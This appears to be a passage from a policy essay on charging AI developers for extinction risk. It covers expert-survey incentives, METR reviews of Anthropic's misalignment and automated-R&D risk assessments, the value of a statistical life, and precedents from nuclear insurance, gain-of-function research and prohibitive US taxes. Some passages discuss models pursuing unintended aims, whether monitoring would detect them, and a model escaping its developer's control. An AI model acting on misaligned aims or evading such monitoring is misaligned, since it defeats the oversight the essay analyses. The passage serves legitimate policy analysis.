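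Developers have another reason to understate the risk, since they pay the fee. If officials averaged 100 answers and one developer reported zero instead of 1 in 50,000, the average would fall by 1%, saving that developer $680 million on a $68 billion charge. The payment for honesty would have to be worth more than that. Trout suggests either making the payments much larger or ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee. The second method removes the reason to understate the risk but gives developers a reason to exaggerate it, because higher estimates would raise their competitors' fees.

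Developers might also collude to give low answers. Trout would fine them heavily for this and reward whistleblowers. Published surveys of experts also weaken the method, because it needs experts to predict their colleagues' answers from what they privately know. Trout would bar participants from polling experts shortly beforehand, but researchers already publish surveys such as Grace's, and well-known scientists announce their own estimates. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

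A more basic limit is that the payments reward experts for sincere answers, which can still be wrong. If all the experts share a mistaken assumption, the survey results will reflect it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on an earlier risk report by Anthropic, cites METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys similar to one in Anthropic's argument. Officials would also have to ask about each developer's model separately, or a developer's safety work would not lower its fee.

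Still, the survey has one advantage over an inspection, because a developer's staff can draw on secret information in their estimate without revealing it.

### What an outside reviewer can judge today

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has recently tried to judge individual developers. In October 2026 it assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues in that section, for example, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is "very unlikely". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

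Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably "low", but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

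If a model is judged safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that judgment is little evidence that the next model will be safe. This is a problem for anyone setting a charge, because a fee on training would apply to the next model.

"Low" could also mean an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and the charge for US lives would be $340 billion in the first case and $340 million in the second. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic's report considers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons as well as misalignment, and even these three are not a complete list of the ways its models could cause a catastrophe.

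Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers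 were also very uncertain about it. More access therefore helped the reviewers assess the risk, but gave neither them nor Anthropic a precise estimate.

Dividing a charge among developers would also require comparable assessments of all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes a start on this with a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four took part voluntarily, when an unfavourable finding would not have cost them a fee. If a finding could add billions of dollars to a bill, they would have good reason to share less, so officials would need the legal power to demand the evidence.

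## What monetary value to put on extinction

Setting a risk charge requires a dollar value for the loss as well as a probability. Most of the calculations so far have used $10 million per life. That figure comes from studies of small, everyday risks, so it may not apply to extinction.

### How agencies value a life

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the value of a statistical life with an example. Researchers ask 100,000 people what they would pay to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

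Researchers also look at what people do. If a job adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it value the risk at $10 million per expected death. Prices of bicycle helmets and smoke alarms give similar evidence.

The US Department of Health and Human Services uses a higher figure for 2026, $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) derives it from a review of studies that gave a midpoint of $9 million in 2013. Inflation and rising real incomes have since added about 55%. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* uses more recent evidence, about 2,400 estimates from around the world, and arrives at $8.5 million for the United States. At $14.1 million per life, the loss of all American lives comes to $4.8 quadrillion instead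 of $3.4 quadrillion, and Anthropic's break-even probability falls from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 70,000.

Agencies can also decline to put a dollar value on deaths. In January 2026 the EPA stopped doing so for deaths from fine particles and ozone, after long using about $11.7 million a life, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). The R Street Institute, a think tank, said this effectively set the value at zero. An agency that treated AI the same way would charge developers nothing for the risk of extinction.

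At $10 million a life, a 0.1% annual risk gives a charge of $10,000 per person, which is an estimate of what each person would pay to avoid the risk for one year. The $3.4 quadrillion is only an intermediate step in the calculation, and using it doesn't require believing that the American population is worth that sum or that anyone could pay it. The EPA similarly warns that people's answers about small risks do not measure what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

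### Where the method stops working

*Estimating the Values of Mortality Risk Reductions in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* defines the value as the rate at which a person trades wealth against the risk of dying. This rate applies only to small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death if they did not have that much money.

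A simple model shows where the rate begins to fail. Suppose a person has $2 million, counting future earnings, and that their well-being with w million dollars is 12 − 4/w, while death counts as zero. (This is the case where γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses value, is 2.) With $2 million their well-being is 10, and they value small risks at $10 million per expected death. To remove a risk p, they would pay up to x million dollars, where

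12 − 4/(2 − x) = 10(1 − p)

To take on the same risk, they would need at least y million dollars, where

(1 − p)(12 − 4/(2 + y)) = 10

| Risk of death | $10 million times the risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,950 | $10,060 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,200 | $106,400 |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 | $2.5 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $1 million | No sum is enough |

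People can't pay more than they own to avoid a risk, but there is no limit to how much they could demand to bear it. The person in this example would refuse any offer if the risk were above one in six. A government that thinks people have a right to safety, as Soares does, should charge developers the amount people would accept. The choice between the two amounts hardly matters at a 0.1% annual risk, and even at about 1% a year, roughly what Anthropic's head of alignment science implied, they differ by only 12% in this example.

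Income becomes a problem sooner. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, each American would owe or be owed $100,000 a year, but the country produces only about $85,000 per person. People might raise that much once by selling a house, but they could not do it every year.

The surveys and wage studies also concern a person's own death when everyone else survives. If people fear extinction more than that, as Growiec and Prettner suggested, $10 million is too low.

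### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones used the same valuation in 2025 to ask how much the United States should spend on reducing extinction risk from AI. Avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

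In Jones's baseline case, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction within about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculated that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, even if people cared only about their own lives. He then ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk between 0% and 2%, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and how effective the spending was. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was low or hard to reduce.

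These results look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one year. With all ten years' costs included, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

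Safety spending could still be worthwhile, because Jones's baseline assumes that it reduces risk very little. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are far more optimistic. They list precautions against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even at $7 million a life and with heavy discounting, that reduction would be worth $646 billion to Americans. In Jones's baseline, the same reduction in AI risk alone costs more than 20 times as much as their whole programme. There is little evidence for either assumption about how much spending reduces risk.

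The best amount to spend on safety is a different quantity from the charge. In Shavell's notation, the spending is x, the cost of care, and the charge is p(x)h, the expected harm that remains. If nothing could reduce a 0.1% annual risk, society should spend nothing on safety, but the charge for US lives would still be $3.4 trillion. If a $1 billion repair removed the risk, society should spend the $1 billion, and the charge would fall to zero. So 8% of GDP would not be a suitable charge even if Jones's calculation were right. Jones ended by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax need only raise what researchers can usefully spend, which may be a small fraction of the expected loss.

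### Whether lives in poorer countries should count for less

The $82 quadrillion figure for all lives assumes that everyone on Earth would pay as much as an American to avoid a risk of death. The average income in low-income countries is about $2,300 a year, so most people there could not pay $10,000 to avoid a 0.1% risk.

*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the value of a statistical life (VSL) for each country's income. It divides the US value by US income per person, which gives a ratio of 156, and multiplies each country's income per person by that ratio. In international dollars, which correct for differences in prices, the average value is $10.29 million in high-income countries, $360,000 in low-income countries and $3.76 million for the world. Across 8.2 billion people, the world figure gives a loss of $31 quadrillion.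 The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the world average at $2.7 million, for a total of $22 quadrillion.

Anthropic's break-even probability for all lives is then 1 in 450,000 or 1 in 330,000, up from 1 in 1.2 million. The figures for the poorest countries are uncertain because few researchers have studied them. If people's willingness to pay falls faster than their income, as Pega and colleagues assume in one test, the value for low-income countries drops from $360,000 to about $60,000.

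Adjusting the value of a life for income makes sense when a poor country is spending its own money. A poor country's government that spent as much per life on road safety as the United States does would have little left for food or schools. But a charge on AI developers takes no money from the people at risk, so their low incomes are no reason to reduce it. If the charge were paid to them as compensation, with the adjustment, someone in a low-income country would receive $360 for a 0.1% risk and someone in a high-income country would receive $10,290. Many of the poorer recipients might accept because they were poor, even though they would face the same danger as the richer ones.

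The OECD normally recommends a separate value of life for each country, but says a single value may suit policies that affect several countries, such as those on climate change. The case for a single value is even clearer for extinction, which would affect every country. That value need not be the American one, which gives a total of $82 quadrillion. Valuing every life at $3.76 million gives $31 quadrillion, the same total as the adjusted national values, so a government can treat all lives equally without basing the charge on the higher figure.

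### People who have not been born

All of these totals leave out future generations. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh set out two positions from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of well-being in it, so extinction also destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is harmed by never existing. Leigh acknowledged that the total view has difficulties but found it hard to believe that further lives worth living have no value. Parents care about their great-great-grandchildren, and politicians talk of leaving a better world.

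Leigh added that future people have no way to defend themselves. They cannot vote, buy insurance or sue, which is a good reason for the living to consider them. But no market shows what they would pay to exist, so officials would have to invent a price on their behalf.

The price depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose the population stays at 8.2 billion and people live for 80 years, so that about 100 million are born each year. At $10 million each, one year's births are worth about $1 quadrillion. If r is the yearly discount rate, all future births together are worth

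$1 quadrillion / r

Future lives, discounted at 5% a year, add about $20 quadrillion to the $82 quadrillion value placed on everyone now alive. They add about $100 quadrillion at 1% and about $1 quintillion (a thousand quadrillion) at 0.1%. Economists commonly discount money at 3% to 5% a year. Leigh pointed out that discounting lives at 5% makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

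The risk of extinction is itself a reason to discount the future. If humanity has a 1% chance of extinction every year, a person due to be born in a century has only a 37% chance of being born. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes that a greater risk of extinction therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it, because there is less future to protect. The effect is large only if the danger persists. If one dangerous period is followed by safety, the distant future keeps most of its value.

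Shulman and Thornley care about the long-term future, but they argue that governments should not base policy on it. Many citizens reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The idea would also justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley would have governments count what living citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, a trivial addition to a full risk charge. That amount could grow if more people came to care. In a survey they cite, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% after a prompt to consider the long term.

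Their objection also has some force against a charge, although AI companies and their customers would bear the cost instead of taxpayers. If each of the next hundred generations counted as much as the present one, Anthropic's break-even probability would be about 1 in 120 million. No developer could show that its risk was that low with existing methods, so the charge would in practice exclude developers permanently.

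### When the expected loss has no finite value

Some arguments treat the loss from extinction as infinite. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that complete ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any probability above zero outweighs every possible gain. The break-even probability is then zero. A developer that cut its risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion would owe an infinite amount both before and after, so the charge would give it no reason to reduce the risk. The argument also can't justify abandoning AI, because humanity might die out without it, and that loss would be infinite too.

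An expected loss can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. Suppose a $100 trillion loss has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the probability halves each time the loss doubles. A $200 trillion loss then has a probability of 1 in 2,000, and so on. Each size of loss adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so if there is no largest size, the expected loss is infinite. If the probability instead fell by three quarters with each doubling, the sizes would add $100 billion, $50 billion, $25 billion and so on, for a total of $200 billion. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly, as in the first case.

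*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) argues that nobody has observed extreme warming, and that the evidence people can gather is too limited to rule out ever worse outcomes. It also assumes that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these imply that the expected loss from climate change has no finite value, so cost–benefit analysis gives no usable answer. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

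In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but replied that the theorem requires special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. The distribution's tail must be fat enough, and the possible loss must be unlimited. If each life has a finite value, the loss from the deaths of everyone now alive is limited, so the second condition fails. If the losses in the example stop at $82 quadrillion, only ten loss sizes remain and the expected loss is $1 trillion.

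In a 2011 article, Weitzman wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. The basic idea, that unlikely but extreme possibilities can account for most of an expected loss, also applies to AI. Officials therefore cannot safely leave these possibilities out just because the estimates are poor.

### How far the valuation moves the charge

The next table applies the main choices to the superforecasters' estimate of a 1 in 20,000 annual risk from AI, the lowest of the group estimates. As before, the last column assumes that Anthropic pays for its share of the risk out of $68 billion of revenue.

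| Lives counted and value of each | Loss | Anthropic's break-even probability | Charge for all AI risk | Largest share Anthropic could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, $6.6 million | $2.2 quadrillion | 1 in 33,000 | $112 billion | 61% |
| US, $14.1 million | $4.8 quadrillion | 1 in 70,000 | $240 billion | 28% |
| World, $2.7 million | $22 quadrillion | 1 in 330,000 | $1.1 trillion | 6% |
| World, $3.76 million | $31 quadrillion | 1 in 450,000 | $1.5 trillion | 4% |
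| World, $14.1 million | $116 quadrillion | 1 in 1.7 million | $5.8 trillion | 1% |
| World, $10 million, with future births discounted at 1% | $185 quadrillion | 1 in 2.7 million | $9.2 trillion | 0.7% |

Even on the lowest valuation, the total charge slightly exceeds Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue of $108 billion a year. Anthropic could pay its share if it caused less than about three-fifths of the risk. If the risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, the AI researchers' median estimate, every charge is ten times as large. Anthropic could then pay only if it caused less than 6% of the risk on the lowest valuation, or less than 0.4% on the income-adjusted valuation for the world.

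The top two rows also show only what one country would charge. If every government charged developers for its own citizens at locally adjusted values, developers would owe the world total in the fourth row.

Valuing extinction at 20 years of world output, or $2 quadrillion, leaves out the value of the lives themselves. Even at that value, the total charge would fall only to $100 billion.

The highest loss in the table is about 80 times the lowest. The annual probabilities differ by a factor of about 200, from the superforecasters' estimate to the estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science. A developer that wants an affordable charge would therefore gain more by disputing the probability, or its own share of it, than by disputing the value of a life.

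## What happened when other activities faced charges they could not pay

No government has billed an AI developer for the risk of extinction, but researchers have proposed similar charges for nuclear plants and for experiments with dangerous viruses. Congress has also taxed some products so heavily that few people could profit from selling them, and the Supreme Court has had to decide whether these charges counted as taxes.

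### An insurance premium for German nuclear plants

In April 2011, weeks after the Fukushima disaster, Günther, Karau and colleagues worked out what German nuclear plants would pay for insurance that covered the full cost of a disaster (*Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*). The owners' liability was already unlimited, according to the European Nuclear Society, but the law only required them to show that they could pay €2.5 billion. The German Renewable Energy Federation, which had an interest in a high figure, commissioned the study from the researchers, who worked for an insurance consultancy in Leipzig.

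They put the loss at €6.09 trillion, more than twice Germany's yearly output at the time. For most kinds of damage they gathered published estimates and gave half the weight to the highest. Their 20 estimates for fatal cancers, for example, ran from €81 billion to €7.5 trillion. They then added a safety margin of €190 billion.

To save €6.09 trillion over 100 years at 2% interest, a nuclear plant would have to pay €19.5 billion a year. pv magazine's *True cost of nuclear examined in new study* (2011) put a plant's profit at about €1 million a day, so the premium would be about 53 times the profit. It would add €0.14 to the price of each kilowatt-hour if all 17 German plants shared one fund, and €2.36 if each had its own. If they had to save the money in ten years, those figures would rise to €3.96 and €67.30. Bizet and Lévêque's *Assessing the risks of nuclear accidents* implies a total production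 cost of about €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, so even the lowest of these premiums would more than double it.

Günther and colleagues based these premiums on how fast a plant would have to save to hold the whole sum by a certain date, so unlike expected losses, they are the same whether a disaster is likely or almost impossible. They also tried a version that used the probability. For a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, they spread the saving over 1,000 years, and compound interest cut the premium to €305.83 a year, far below the expected loss of €6.09 billion a year. They rejected the low figure because a disaster might happen on the first day, when the fund was empty.

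The next table multiplies their loss by several probabilities instead, which gives a full risk charge for one plant.

| Annual probability for one reactor | Origin of the probability | Full risk charge | Per kilowatt-hour | Multiple of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The Leipzig terrorism scenario | €6.1 billion | €0.74 | 17 |
| 1 in 3,700 | Worst accidents so far, worldwide | €1.6 billion | €0.20 | 4.5 |
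| 1 in 33,000 | German risk study, without emergency measures | €183 million | €0.02 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | European Commission research project | €61 million | €0.007 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | German Federal Environment Agency | €0.6 million | €0.0001 | 0.002 |

A plant could pay the charge out of its profit if the annual probability of a major accident was below about 1 in 17,000. Experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, as they do for AI, although engineers had been studying reactors for decades. Bizet and Lévêque would not rely on the accident record, because there have been few major accidents and reactors differ. They would not rely on engineers' calculations alone either, since these leave out causes nobody has thought of and assume that regulators do their job. The second row overstates the charge because it assumes that every major accident would be as bad as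 the Leipzig worst case, and Fukushima did far less damage.

Other estimates are far lower. Bizet and Lévêque cite a literature survey that put the expected cost of accidents at €0.0003 to €0.003 per kilowatt-hour. CE Delft's *the external costs of nucleair power* estimated the uninsured risk at several million euros a year per plant, or dozens of times more after allowing for people's particular dislike of disasters. A charge at the higher figure might take a large part of a plant's profit.

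Germany never collected such a premium and instead closed its plants by law. Only nine of the 17 were still running at the end of March 2011, and after Fukushima the government brought forward its planned exit from nuclear power, at a cost of €100 billion by one estimate. The last three plants shut in April 2023. In Japan, Yamana and Ban (2011) wrote papers for a government committee on the cost of nuclear power and disagreed about what to charge. Ban, who worked for an anti-nuclear group, recommended the Leipzig study to the committee. Yamana, a professor at Kyoto University, wanted the price of electricity to include the cost of accidents up to a certain size, and the state to pay for anything larger as a cost of its energy policy.

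### Pandemic risk as part of a research grant

In 2012 scientists published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Supporters of such gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more infectious or more harmful, said it would help people prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared it would start one. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some of this work while it considered the risks.

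*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) suggested adding the expected damage from each risky project to its cost in the grant application. Reviewers would judge the project's scientific value as usual and consider whether it was worth the full price. Nobody would have to quantify the benefits, which the government's consultants had not managed to do. A laboratory would either buy compulsory insurance, with a cap because no insurer could pay for a pandemic, or pay a charge to a public body. That body would estimate the risk and convert expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life.

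Farquhar and colleagues did not estimate the charge, but it can be calculated from the risk estimates that scientists were debating. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. At $10 million a life, the laboratory would owe between $20 billion and $14 trillion a year. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the 2012 experiments, calculated that an accident would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even if that pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the charge would be about $400,000 a year, which a well-funded laboratory could pay.

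The estimate by the consultants, Gryphon Scientific, fell between the two. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that they put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They thought an escaped flu virus might kill 4 million to 80 million people. The charge for the whole field would be $800 million a year using both low figures and $800 billion using both high ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spends less than $50 billion a year in total.

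The proposal was not meant as a ban. An earlier working paper, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), recommended that governments raise research budgets enough to cover the new cost, so that scientists could do as much work as before but would have a reason to choose safer projects. Governments could do this if the cost were $800 million a year, but could not realistically do it at $800 billion. At the higher price, reviewers would never choose the experiment. The laboratory would spend the money on something else, whereas a company whose main business is frontier AI has far fewer alternatives.

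Farquhar and colleagues also saw that laboratories might hide accidents if reporting one increased their next charge. They suggested leaving recent accidents out of the calculation or forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident. This would protect reporting, but it would also ignore some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous. The same problem would arise with AI developers, who often learn about a near miss before anyone else.

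The government eventually chose a prohibition. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. Projects that might prove dangerous need a risk–benefit assessment and a review by an independent body before they can receive federal funding. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous results can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. A compulsory charge could from the start have covered laboratories that take no federal money, but the policy does not yet apply to them. Officials will look at ways to reach them.

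Some microbiologists object that the ban on gain-of-function research could also stop research into preventing and treating illness. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

### Three products that Congress taxed heavily

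Congress has several times set a tax so high that it could hardly have expected people to keep paying it. The table gives approximate prices.

| Product | Tax | Compared with the product's price or earnings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes issued by state banks, from 1866 | 10% of face value | More than the 6–7% a bank might earn in a year by lending the note | Notes in circulation fell from about $143 million in 1865 to about $4 million in 1867 |
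| White phosphorus matches, from 1913 | 2 cents per hundred | About twice the price | Manufacture stopped |
| Machine guns, from 1934 | $200 each time one was made or sold | About the price of a Thompson submachine gun | Legal sales became rare but did not end |

During the Civil War, Congress created national banks whose notes would replace the many kinds issued by state banks. Few state banks joined the new system until Congress passed the 10% tax on their notes in 1865. Senator John Sherman, who argued for the tax, openly wanted state bank notes to disappear. They did, and hundreds of state banks became national ones. But the tax applied only to notes, so state banks could still live on deposits as customers came to pay by cheque over the following decades. By the 1890s there were again as many state banks as national banks. A fee on large training runs could likewise end those runs while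 developers found other ways to make their models more capable.

The 1912 federal tax on white phosphorus matches is the best example of a charge that removed a danger at little cost. White phosphorus poisoned workers and rotted their jawbones, a disease called phossy jaw. Most members of Congress thought they had no power to ban its use in factories, so they passed a tax that no factory could afford. They also banned imports and exports of the matches, so manufacturers could not move abroad and keep selling to Americans.

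Manufacturers already had a safer ingredient, phosphorus sesquisulphide, that made an equally good match at a slightly higher cost. The largest company, Diamond Match, owned the American patent, and its competitors feared that the tax would give Diamond the whole market. Diamond gave up the patent in 1911, with encouragement from President Taft. The bill passed the next year, and Americans continued to use matches as before.

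AI has no such substitute yet. People could keep using models already released, which do many of the same jobs, but developers train new models to do what the old ones cannot. The equivalent of the safer match would be a way to build an equally capable model that everyone could see was much less dangerous. A developer that invented one would profit greatly under the full risk charge, which might force all its rivals to close. The government would then face the same problem it had with Diamond, how to get the method to everyone else. An import ban would also be harder to enforce on software than on matches, and it would not protect against a foreign model that escaped its developer's control.

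The machine-gun tax was a response to gangsters' use of the weapons. The attorney general, Homer Cummings, told Congress in 1934 that a ban might raise a constitutional question, whereas a tax was clearly legal. The tax was prohibitive for most buyers at the time. But Congress fixed it at $200, equivalent to nearly $5,000 today, and inflation has since reduced its real value. In 1986 Congress forbade private buyers to acquire newly made machine guns. Older ones remain legal to trade and often sell for well over $10,000, so the tax, once about equal to the price of a gun, is now often less than 2% of it. A fixed charge on AI could stop being prohibitive more quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so a sum it could not afford in 2025 might have been a minor expense by the end of 2026.

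### When a court calls a tax a penalty

The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress, including the power to tax. Until the late 1930s, the Supreme Court read Congress's power to regulate business narrowly, so Congress repeatedly used taxes instead. Opponents of each tax argued that it was really a prohibition.

The first important case was Veazie Bank v. Fenno (1869), in which a bank in Maine challenged the tax on its notes and lost. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had helped to set up the national banks as Treasury secretary, wrote that judges could not strike down a tax for being too high. If Congress taxed oppressively, voters would have to deal with it. He also wrote that Congress had the power to provide a national currency and could therefore restrain notes that competed with it, so the tax was a means to something Congress could have done directly.

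In McCray v. United States (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on margarine of a quarter of a cent a pound, or 10 cents a pound if the maker had coloured it yellow to look like butter. The Court refused to ask whether Congress really wanted revenue or was protecting dairy farmers. It left open the possibility of striking down a tax that Congress plainly used only to destroy rights that no government may destroy, but it did not consider selling yellow margarine to be such a right.

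In the Child Labor Tax Case (Bailey v. Drexel Furniture) of 1922, the Supreme Court held that a federal tax on companies employing children was a penalty. The Court had already struck down a federal ban on goods made with child labour, and Congress had responded by taxing 10% of the yearly profits of any company that employed children below certain ages or for too many hours. Drexel, a furniture maker in North Carolina, paid about $6,300 because it had employed one boy under 14. Chief Justice William Howard Taft's opinion noted that a company owed the same percentage whether it employed one child for a day or 500 for a year. A company that had honestly mistaken a child's age owed nothing, and the law normally excuses such mistakes when it imposes punishments rather than taxes. Labour inspectors also helped to enforce the tax.

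Ninety years later, in NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), the Supreme Court ruled on the payment that President Obama's health law demanded from people without medical insurance. Congress had called it a penalty, but the Court upheld it as a tax by five votes to four. For most people the payment was much less than the price of insurance, and by law it could never be more, so going without insurance remained a real choice. The payment did not depend on whether anyone had knowingly done wrong. The tax authority collected it but could not prosecute people for failing to pay. Officials expected it to bring in about $4 billion a year. Chief Justice John Roberts declined to say exactly when a tax becomes severe enough to be a penalty.

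### How a full risk charge on AI would fare

| | Child labour tax (struck down) | Health insurance payment (upheld) | Full risk charge on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the amount is set | The same 10% of profit for one child or 500 | By income, up to the price of insurance | In proportion to the risk, without limit |
| Depends on knowing wrongdoing | Yes | No | No |
| Who enforces it | Tax officials and labour inspectors | Tax officials | Tax officials, using safety experts' estimates |

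The charge does well on the first two tests. A developer that halved its risk would owe half as much, a proportionality that Taft found missing from the child labour tax. A developer that had taken every precaution would still owe something for the remaining risk. The result on enforcement is less clear, because someone other than a tax collector has to judge how dangerous each model is.

The main difficulty is the size of the charge. People without health insurance could choose to pay the tax on going uninsured that the Supreme Court upheld in 2012, but Anthropic could not pay $3.4 trillion for a 0.1% annual risk, so the government would receive nothing. The Court has, however, accepted taxes that raise very little. In Sonzinsky v. United States (1937), it upheld a yearly tax on machine-gun dealers, noting that 27 dealers had paid it in 1934 and 22 in 1935. In United States v. Sanchez (1950),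 it upheld a tax of $100 an ounce on certain transfers of marijuana, though the revenue was negligible.

A formula that bases the charge on risk would also be easier to defend than a flat prohibitive fee, because it would collect money from safer developers and exclude others only until they reduced their risk. If no developer could get its risk low enough, judges might conclude that the formula had the same effect as a flat prohibitive fee.

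The answer matters much less now than in 1922, because the Court has since allowed Congress to regulate almost any economic activity that affects trade between states, and frontier AI surely does. Congress could probably ban large training runs. In the insurance case, a majority of the justices thought the power over commerce did not reach people who merely declined to buy something, but AI developers are engaged in an activity that Congress can regulate. A charge that failed as a tax might therefore be upheld as a penalty for breaking a safety rule, if Congress had written such a rule. Congress would also need its commerce power to adopt Trout's proposal that a developer who skips the expert survey may not train a frontier model, since that part is a prohibition whatever the fee is called.

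The Constitution forbids excessive fines, so if the charge is a penalty, a developer could argue that $3.4 trillion is excessive when nobody has yet been hurt. If it is a tax, the taxpayer normally has to pay first and sue for a refund afterwards. No developer could pay $3.4 trillion, so it might have to stop before any court heard its case, unless Congress provided a faster route.

It is also uncertain how much Congress could leave to officials. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court let a federal agency adjust the rate of a fee on telephone companies, because Congress had said what the money was for and told the agency to collect enough for that purpose. A full risk charge has no revenue target. Officials would choose a probability, and published estimates differ by a factor of 200 or more. Congress could reduce this problem by fixing the value of a life and the method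 for estimating the risk, but that might not satisfy the Court.

A charge that nobody pays might also have trouble in the Senate. Budget reconciliation, which would let it pass without facing a filibuster, excludes measures that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. A charge set at a level developers could afford would qualify more easily than one that drove them out of the industry.

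### Whether an uninsurable activity can continue

An activity can also become impossible without a tax, if insurers refuse to cover it. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an activity that cannot be insured is "effectively prohibited". It gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil, whose insurance the United States and its allies cut off in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require ships to have this insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo.

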